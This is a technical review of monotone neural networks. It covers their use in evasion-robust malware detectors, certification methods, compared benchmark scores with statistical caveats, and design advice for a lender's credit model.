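If monotonicity is the only requirement, monotone boosted trees are better than the logic ensemble on both measures, but the logic ensemble can also satisfy the other properties. For websites that secretly use visitors' computers to mine cryptocurrency, proving every property except redundancy left detection at 100% but raised false alarms from 0.3% to 3.2%. The logic ensemble is also much slower to train, with a median time of 29 hours for the Twitter accounts and three days for a larger dataset of links, compared with about a minute for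 ordinary boosted trees.

### Can every robust detector be made monotone?

Gimenez and colleagues ask whether using only monotone classifiers rules out any robust detectors. They call a detector robust if no change available to the attacker can make a detected program undetected. They prove that any robust detector can be rewritten as a monotone function of new features calculated from the original ones.

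The proof orders programs by their scores and chooses new features that respect this order. The simplest choice is a single new feature, the score itself. Any detector, robust or not, is trivially monotone in this feature, so the theorem is useful only if the attacker also cannot lower the new feature.

The proof requires that an attack never lower the score, but the definition of robustness requires only that the score stay at or above τ. If τ = 0.5 and an attack lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.8, the detector can still be robust, but its score is not a feature that the attacker can only raise.

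We can repair the proof by using the detector's decision as the new feature, with 1 for an alarm and 0 for none. By definition, no attack on a robust detector can change a 1 into a 0. The theorem therefore holds for decisions, meaning that a monotone classifier with the right features can match the decisions of any robust detector. But we can't use the proof to find those features, because the feature it uses is the output of a robust detector we already have.

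### Learning the features from examples of attacks

ERDALT, a method that Gimenez and colleagues derive from this theorem, tries to learn suitable features by placing a linear layer L in front of a monotone network. Suppose each step of an attack changes the original features by a fixed vector δ, whatever the program. For example, replacing one system call with an equivalent one lowers the first call's count by 1 and raises the second's by 1. If replacements can go both ways, neither count is safe to use, but the sum of the two counts never changes.

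Training penalises L whenever L(δ) has a negative entry for a known δ. If no such entries remain, an attack of n steps changes the new features by

L(x″) − L(x′) = L(δ₁) + … + L(δₙ) ≥ 0,

and the monotone network's score can't fall.

The proof requires a complete and finite list of the possible δ. In practice, the list comes from examples of attacks, so it may be incomplete. The effect of a step may also depend on the program. In EMBER's histograms, for example, the same added text changes a short file's proportions more than a long one's. Gimenez and colleagues therefore call ERDALT empirically robust, not certified.

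They trained the detectors on 12,000 malicious and 12,000 harmless Windows programs. The methods that learn from attacks also had 1,033 examples of modified malware. To measure robustness, they ran eight automated attacks on 200 malicious programs that the detector had caught, and counted the programs that it still caught after every attack.

| Features | Model | AUC | Still caught |
|---|---|---|---|
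| EMBER | Ordinary network | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| EMBER | Monotone network | 87.4% | 71.5% |
| EMBER | Linear layer, then ordinary network | 94.3% | 91.0% |
| EMBER | ERDALT | 93.0% | 96.0% |
| EMBER | ERDALT, also trained on attacked files | 85.5% | 100% |
| EMBER, fragile features removed | Random forest | 95.2% | 100% |
| EMBER, fragile features removed | Monotone boosted trees | 86.7% | 100% |
| 40 hand-picked features | Monotone network | 69.0% | 100% |
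| 40 hand-picked features | Random forest | 94.6% | 98.5% |

With the full EMBER features, the monotone network was easier to evade than the ordinary one. Monotonicity gives no protection when an attacker can lower feature values, and it prevents the network from using features whose low values indicate malware. ERDALT's linear layer recovers accuracy and robustness.

A simpler method did better than ERDALT on both measures. It removes every feature whose value fell in any of the attack examples and trains a random forest, a combination of decision trees, on the rest. The forest isn't monotone, so there is no proof that it will resist other attacks. It withstood attacks on 200 programs, but that result is compatible with a true evasion rate of about 1.5%. Monotone boosted trees trained on the same features are proven to resist any attack that never lowers those features, but their AUC is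 8.5 points lower.

### Keeping the strongest evidence

In *More Is Never Less*, Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) reduce the loss of accuracy by changing how a detector combines evidence. Their detector, MalSets, treats an Android app as a set of strings, such as the permissions the app requests and the system functions it calls. This is a form of multiple-instance learning, in which a set counts as positive if at least one of its members does.

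An ordinary network adds up the contributions of all the strings. If a suspicious string contributes 3 to a neuron and a harmless-looking one contributes −2, adding the second lowers the sum from 3 to 1. MalSets takes the maximum instead, which stays at 3. In full, it works in three steps:

1. A text encoder and a small network turn each string into 200 numbers.
2. For each of the 200 positions, MalSets keeps the largest value found in any string.
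3. A linear layer with non-negative weights turns these maxima into the score.

Adding strings can't lower a maximum, so it can't lower the score. Only the last layer needs non-negative weights. The networks in the first step can have weights of either sign because they process each string separately and the attacker leaves the original strings in place.

In the threat model, the attacker can add code from harmless apps but can't remove or disguise anything. Herzog and colleagues tested five attacks, from random additions to a search with full knowledge of the detector, with up to 100 additions per app. They used one dataset, Hypercube, which contains 224,965 Google Play apps, about a tenth of them malware. They trained the detectors on apps from 2021 and tested them on 30 months of later apps, with 400 newly labelled apps for retraining each month.

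They measured performance by F1, which combines the share of malware a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The table shows results for the strongest attack, and the "evaded" figures are shares of the malware the detector caught before the attack.

| Detector | F1, no attack | Evaded | F1, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network (DeepDrebin) | 37.5% | 100% | 0% |
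| The same with non-negative weights | 13.1% | 0% | 13.1% |
| Boosted trees | 38.1% | 100% | 0% |
| Monotone boosted trees | 23.9% | 0% | 23.9% |
| MalSets without the sign constraint | 48.1% | 96.5% | 2.3% |
| MalSets | 38.4% | 0% | 38.4% |

The evasion rates of 0% follow from the proof, so the experiment is mainly useful for measuring how much accuracy monotonicity loses. MalSets keeps far more of its accuracy than the other monotone detectors in the table. Herzog and colleagues also tried non-negative weights in only the last layer of DeepDrebin, which adds up contributions before that layer. The attack still evaded it every time, as we would expect from the example ReLU(m − b).

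The text encoder allows MalSets to use strings that did not exist when it was trained, which matters because 85% of the distinct strings in the test period never occur in the training year. But the encoder isn't what makes the detector accurate, since a version without it, which recognises a fixed list of 100,000 strings, reached an F1 of 40.5%. More strings do help to separate malware from harmless apps. Herzog and colleagues report that the problem described earlier, where a harmless app contains all the same features, affects 32% of malware with a list of 10,000 strings and 3% with all strings.

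F1 doesn't show how much of the drop in performance comes from missed malware and how much from false alarms, and the paper doesn't report the two rates separately. An F1 of 38.4% could mean that MalSets catches 24% of malware with no false alarms, or that it catches all malware with about three false alarms for each correct one. Without the sign constraint, catching all malware would mean about two false alarms for each correct one. For comparison, Herzog and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Incer and colleagues, in which a monotone detector for Windows programs lost about 13% of its detection rate.

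The advantage of monotonicity shrinks if the defender can learn from attacks. When attacked apps were included in the monthly retraining, evasion of the unconstrained version fell to 24.5% and its F1 recovered to 36.7%, 1.7 points below MalSets. When the attacker also tried to keep these apps out of the retraining data, by making the detector classify them as harmless with high confidence, the unconstrained version's F1 reached only 30.3%.

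Removing a string from an app can never raise MalSets' monotone score, and it lowers the score if that string supplied one of the maxima and the weight on that maximum is positive. Monotonicity therefore doesn't guarantee robustness to the removal of harmless features, although Herzog and colleagues claim it does. They leave the removal of malicious features as an open problem. An attacker who can delete or rename strings without breaking the app may still evade MalSets.

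## Guarantees, accuracy and cost compared

The malware detectors above get their guarantee from their architecture, but detect somewhat less malware as a result. Other methods have different drawbacks, such as the time a solver takes to run or extra computation for every prediction.

| Route | Guarantee | When the cost falls | Activations and size | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty only | None | Training | Any | The output falls between sampled inputs |
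| Train and verify | Monotone on the box, up to solver tolerance | Training and repeated checks | Exact for ReLU; impractical near 1,000 switches per block | The loop may never stop |
| Prediction-time envelope | Monotone on the box, if every search is exact | Each prediction | Small ReLU networks | An unfinished search breaks the order; a false peak raises all higher inputs |
| SMiLE | Monotone on the box up to the solver's threshold, or a limit on the fall | Training, with many searches | Any backbone; small networks for the limits | Zero violation leaves the backbone no influence |
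| Sign-constrained weights | Monotone everywhere | Design and training | Non-decreasing activations; any size | Convex if every activation is ReLU; gradients can vanish or explode |
| Lattice | Monotone on the grid's box | Training under inequalities | Interpolation; at least twice as many values per added feature | The grid is too coarse or too large |
| Integral | Monotone everywhere in one feature, if integration is exact | Each prediction | Any network with non-negative output | Limits how several monotone features interact |
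| Slope-limited | Monotone everywhere | Design and training | Works best with sorting activations; any size | The output can't rise faster than 2λ |

The difference between "on the box" and "everywhere" matters when an input lies outside the range the designer expected. Nolte, Kitouni and Williams (2023), in *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks*, fitted slope-limited and ordinary networks to noisy data with one input. Outside the range of the data, the ordinary networks' outputs rose or fell unpredictably, while the slope-limited networks' outputs never fell. Clipping every input to the box before passing it to a certified network gives the same protection, because clipping preserves the order and so makes the combination monotone everywhere.

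### Reported scores on five datasets

Papers on monotone networks often use the same five datasets. Three are classification tasks, on reoffending (COMPAS, 4 of 13 features monotone), loan default (5 of 28) and heart disease (2 of 13). The other two are regression tasks, on blog comments (8 of 276) and fuel economy (Auto MPG, 3 of 7). The table gives test accuracy for classification, root-mean-square error for blog comments and mean squared error for fuel economy.

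| Method | COMPAS | Blog | Loan | Auto MPG | Heart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monotone boosted trees | 68.5 ± 0.1% | 0.176 ± 0.005 | 63.7 ± 0.1% | – | – |
| Deep lattice network | 67.9 ± 0.3% | 0.161 ± 0.001 | 65.1 ± 0.2% | 13.34 ± 2.42 | 86 ± 2% |
| Minimum of maxima | 67.8 ± 0.1% | 0.163 ± 0.001 | 64.9 ± 0.1% | 10.14 ± 1.54 | 75 ± 4% |
| Non-negative weights, ReLU | 67.3 ± 0.9% | 0.168 ± 0.001 | 65.1 ± 0.1% | – | – |
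| Non-negative weights, sigmoid | 69.3 ± 0.1% | 0.154 ± 0.001 | 65.2 ± 0.1% | 10.31 ± 1.86 | 89 ± 1% |
| Train and verify | 68.8 ± 0.2% | 0.158 ± 0.001 | 65.2 ± 0.1% | – | – |
| Counterexample training with envelope | – | – | – | 8.81 ± 1.81 | 86 ± 3% |
| Several activations derived from one | 69.2 ± 0.2% | 0.154 ± 0.001 | 65.3 ± 0.1% | 8.37 ± 0.08 | 89 ± 0% |
| Slope-limited | 69.3 ± 0.1% | 0.160 ± 0.001 | 65.4 ± 0.1% | 7.58 ± 1.20 | 90 ± 2% |
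| Kim and Lee's design (2024) | 69.3 ± 0.9% | 0.150 ± 0.001 | 65.0 ± 0.1% | 7.44 ± 1.20 | 88 ± 4% |
| Weight's sign chooses the activation | 69.5 ± 0.1% | 0.149 ± 0.001 | 65.4 ± 0.1% | 7.34 ± 0.46 | 94 ± 1% |

SMiLE and the integral design have no monotonicity results here. Francobaldi and colleagues used COMPAS only for fairness.

Few of these numbers come from side-by-side runs. Liu and colleagues trained the boosted trees, lattices, minimum-of-maxima networks and non-negative ReLU networks on the first three datasets, along with their own networks. Sivaraman and colleagues trained lattices and minimum-of-maxima networks on the other two. Nolte and colleagues state that they copied the scores for competing methods from those two papers.

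Sartor and colleagues don't say where their comparison scores come from. The scores for boosted trees, lattices, minima of maxima and slope limits are almost certainly copied from earlier papers, because they match apart from rounding, and independent reruns would hardly agree so closely. The sigmoid scores are probably from a new run, because they differ clearly from those of the ReLU version that Liu and colleagues trained. The scores for Runje and Shankaranarayana's design with several activations and for Kim and Lee's design probably come from the papers that introduced them. The 2025 table therefore still uses a lattice network trained in 2020 as a baseline, and the comparison partly measures how well each team tuned its own method.

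### Do the gaps exceed the spread?

The figures after "±" don't all measure the same thing. Liu and colleagues averaged three runs, Sivaraman and colleagues averaged three random splits of the data, and Sartor and colleagues used several random starting points but don't say how many. A spread over starting points measures how much the score changes when we retrain the network, but not how much it would change with other test data.

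On COMPAS, the best score is 0.7 points above that of train and verify. This gap is larger than the reported spread, but it amounts to about nine of the 1,235 people in Liu and colleagues' test set. If the two models were equally good and disagreed on 5% of the test set, or 62 people, chance alone would typically give one of them a lead of about eight people (√62). The five designs with scores from 69.2% to 69.5% differ by even less, so their scores don't show which is best.

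The loan dataset has 70,212 test records, so a gap of 0.2 points, about 140 loans, is harder to attribute to chance, but it is too small to matter much in practice.

For blog comments, the lowest error is 0.009 below that of train and verify, a gap nine times the reported spread. But Sartor and colleagues tuned their network specially for this dataset, and the choice of features also affects the error. Nolte and colleagues lowered their method's error from 0.160 to 0.155 by keeping only a few important features, a change as large as many of the gaps between methods.

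Auto MPG has only 398 cars, so a 20% test set contains about 80. The lattice error of 13.34 is clearly worse than most of the others, but the errors from 7.34 to 8.81 are hard to rank. Runje and Shankaranarayana's spread of 0.08 suggests that they used one fixed split, since scores vary far more when the split changes. If so, an easy or hard split could explain part of a gap between papers. The choice of split could also have affected the 94% on heart disease, although that score exceeds the others by more than the reported spread.

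### How much size tells us

Three of the datasets have published parameter counts.

| Method | COMPAS | Blog | Loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum of maxima | 42,000 | 27,700 | 29,000 |
| Deep lattice network | 31,403 | 27,903 | 29,949 |
| Train and verify | 23,112 | 8,492 | 8,502 |
| Slope-limited | 37 | 2,225 | 753 |
| Slope-limited, few features | – | 177 | 69 |

The contrast between 37 and 23,112 parameters exaggerates the difference between the methods. Liu and colleagues chose their network by validation accuracy, without favoring smaller networks. In their validation results, a network with 1,302 parameters scored 68.02%, compared with 68.42% for the one they chose, a difference of four people in a validation set of about 987. For blog comments, the smallest of their six networks had the lowest validation error.

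The small size of these networks doesn't show that the design is highly expressive, although Nolte and colleagues take it as evidence of that. With 13 inputs, 37 parameters are enough for two hidden layers of two neurons each, and a linear model has 14. If such a small network matches the best scores on COMPAS, the task needs little flexibility, so COMPAS scores can't be used to tell a flexible design from a rigid one.

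Their stronger evidence is that larger versions fitted every training label in three image datasets, even when the labels were random. This doesn't test the slope limit either, because the right class only has to score highest, by however small a margin.

### Are fixed architectures too restrictive?

Liu and colleagues argue that hand-designed monotone architectures are restrictive or complicated, and Sivaraman and colleagues say the same of lattices. The criticism is correct for ReLU networks with non-negative weights, which can produce only convex functions. Liu and colleagues' networks fitted 27 functions of two inputs better than networks with non-negative weights did. Each function contains a multiple of (x − 0.5)³, which is concave for x below 0.5, so no convex network could have fitted them well.

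Their results on real data depend on the same weakness. Their non-negative networks, which had the same structure as their certified ReLU networks, scored 67.3% on COMPAS. Sartor and colleagues' non-negative networks with sigmoids scored 69.3%, which was higher than the certified networks, and had a lower error than them on blog comments. The poor result therefore seems due more to ReLU than to constraining signs.

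The other complaint, that these designs are hard to train, also has some support. Sartor and colleagues measured the average gradient in networks with 128 neurons per layer on the task of learning x + cos x. As the number of hidden layers increased from four to ten, the gradient fell from 0.0019 to 0.00099 with sigmoids, but rose from 3.54 to 3,311 with non-negative ReLU layers and from 0.010 to 1.259 in their own design. Deep versions of the simple designs are therefore hard to train, but the shared datasets rarely need depth.

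Architecture researchers reply partly with approximation theorems, which prove that suitable weights exist but not that training will find them. For slope-limited networks, the theorem also depends on the activation. To make the output flat in a monotone feature, the network h must fall at exactly the rate λ, and a ReLU network with limited weights may not manage this. For example, |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) needs two output weights of 1. If their absolute values can sum to at most 1, the steepest version is ½|x|.

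Nolte and colleagues therefore use GroupSort, an activation that sorts the values within small groups of neurons. Sorting x and −x puts |x| second, so a single weight of 1 can select it. The theorem covers one way of limiting the weights. They have no proof for another way they describe, but they report finding no function that a deep enough network couldn't fit with it.

The newer architectures match or beat train and verify in all but two comparisons. Train and verify does better than the slope-limited design on blog comments when both use all features (0.158 against 0.160), and better than Kim and Lee's design on loans (65.2% against 65.0%). These results give no sign that modern monotone architectures are too restrictive for these tasks, but they don't show that the architectures would be flexible enough for harder ones.

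Liu and colleagues also tested their method on a fourth dataset, where the task is to detect disease from a chest X-ray and four other features. With a fixed, pretrained image network, their method scored 62.3%, the lowest of the six they compared, while the lattice network scored 65.4%. Training the image network as well raised their score to 66.3%. They say that lattices and boosted trees cannot be trained this way, but elsewhere they describe lattices as differentiable components, which is what such training requires. Nolte and colleagues' design scored 67.6% with the image network fixed and 70.0% with it trained, so monotone architectures can also benefit from end-to-end training.

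### When the constraint helps and when it hurts

None of the tables for COMPAS, blog comments or loans includes an unconstrained neural network, so they can't show how much accuracy a network loses by being monotone. Sivaraman and colleagues do compare against an unconstrained network. With all three Auto MPG features monotone, counterexample training lowered the error from 9.33 to 8.63, and adding the envelope raised it to 8.81. Both changes are well within the spread.

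A small example shows when to expect a gain. Take two equally common inputs, one below the other, and estimate the average outcome at each from n noisy observations. If the estimates fall by D > 0 from the lower input to the higher one, the closest monotone fit replaces both with their average. Let v be the true fall, which is negative if the true outcome rises. The replacement reduces the average squared error by

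D(D − 2v)/4.

If the true outcomes are in the right order, v is at most 0 and this quantity is always positive, so the constraint can only help. If the true outcomes fall, the constraint helps only when noise makes the fall look more than twice as large as it is.

With normally distributed noise, the constraint reduces the expected error as long as v is below about 0.84 times the standard error of D. If the noise has standard deviation 3 and n = 8, the standard error is 1.5, so the constraint still reduces the expected error when the true fall is 1.2. With n = 800, the threshold for v drops to about 0.13. So a slightly wrong constraint can help on a small dataset but hurt on a large one. As n grows, the extra error from the constraint approaches v²/4 rather than zero.

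The upper envelope has a similar guarantee on worst-case error. Suppose the true function m is monotone and the network f is always within e of it. At any input at or below x, the network's output is then at most m(x) + e, so the envelope at x is too. The envelope is also at least f(x), which is at least m(x) − e. Correcting the network therefore can't increase its largest error, though it can increase the average error.

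Sometimes people want the constraint even though it lowers the measured score. Nolte and colleagues designed their networks for LHCb, an experiment at CERN's Large Hadron Collider that must decide in real time which particle collisions to record. The selection should favour particles that travel far before decaying. But the simulated training data label many extreme cases as background, because detector faults also produce them, so an ordinary network learns to reject them. The monotone networks detect a few percent fewer of the wanted decays overall, but they detect long-lived particles at a nearly constant rate. The physicists prefer this because the training data can't include the unknown particles they hope to find.

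This reasoning holds only if there is good reason to impose the order. Sivaraman and colleagues warn that people could use their method to impose monotonicity on features that should not have it.

### An existing network that cannot be retrained

Suppose a lender has a ReLU network that should be monotone in 3 of its 20 inputs, and the lender can't change the weights. The lender first runs an exact check, which takes seconds for a network with one hidden layer of about 100 neurons. If the network passes, the lender can keep using it. If it fails, the two-copy program gives the largest fall v. If the output is a default probability, the lender might accept a proven limit of 0.0001 on the fall, but not one of 0.05.

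If the fall is too large, the envelope can correct each prediction. At three seconds per search, 500 applications a day take 25 minutes. That is practical for a lender, but three seconds is too long for a website that needs an immediate answer.

The lender can also skip the search in parts of the box. If one exact check proves that no x in a region has a lower input with a larger output, predictions in that region need no correction.

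With only three monotone features, the grid correction for black-box functions can replace the solver. For each applicant, the method holds the 17 free features constant and runs the network on a fixed 20 × 20 × 20 grid of monotone feature values. It then replaces the output at each grid point with the largest output at any grid point that is no higher in any of the three features. The corrected values never decrease as a monotone feature increases along the grid, so interpolating between them, as a lattice does, gives a monotone function.

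This takes 8,000 runs of the network. For a network with 23,112 parameters, that is about 185 million multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do in well under a second. The method works for any activation but misses detail between grid points. With eight monotone features, as in the blog dataset, the grid would have 25.6 billion points, and a solver would be better.

### A new model with three monotone features among twenty

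If the lender is building a new model, a monotone architecture is the natural starting point, because it needs no solver during training or use. A single lattice is unsuitable because 20 features need at least 1,048,576 corner values. In the integral design, the three monotone features can't easily interact. If the lender must keep a standard ReLU network, it can still use train and verify, but it must verify each new version.

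A practical design sends the 17 free features through ordinary layers. The output of these layers and the 3 monotone features then go into layers in which the sign of each weight determines the activation. The ordinary layers can't break the order, because their output stays the same when only a monotone feature changes. Sartor and colleagues used three free and three monotone layers of 16 neurons each for COMPAS and the loan data. With 20 inputs, such a network has about 1,700 parameters. A slope-limited network is a good alternative if the score should also be insensitive to small changes in the inputs and the true relationship has no steep jumps.

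The lender should also train an unconstrained network on the same splits, and train both models from several random starting points. If the monotone model is consistently worse, removing one constraint at a time can show which conflicts with the data. The lender then has to decide whether that constraint is wrong or, as at LHCb, the data are misleading.

Features calculated from other features need particular care. The loan dataset includes both annual income and the ratio of debt to income. A model that is monotone in income guarantees only that predicted risk doesn't rise when income rises and the ratio stays the same, but a real pay rise also lowers the ratio. Liu and colleagues also require that risk not fall as the ratio rises, so neither change can raise predicted risk. If the ratio were unconstrained, a pay rise could increase an applicant's predicted risk even though the network satisfied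 every constraint.
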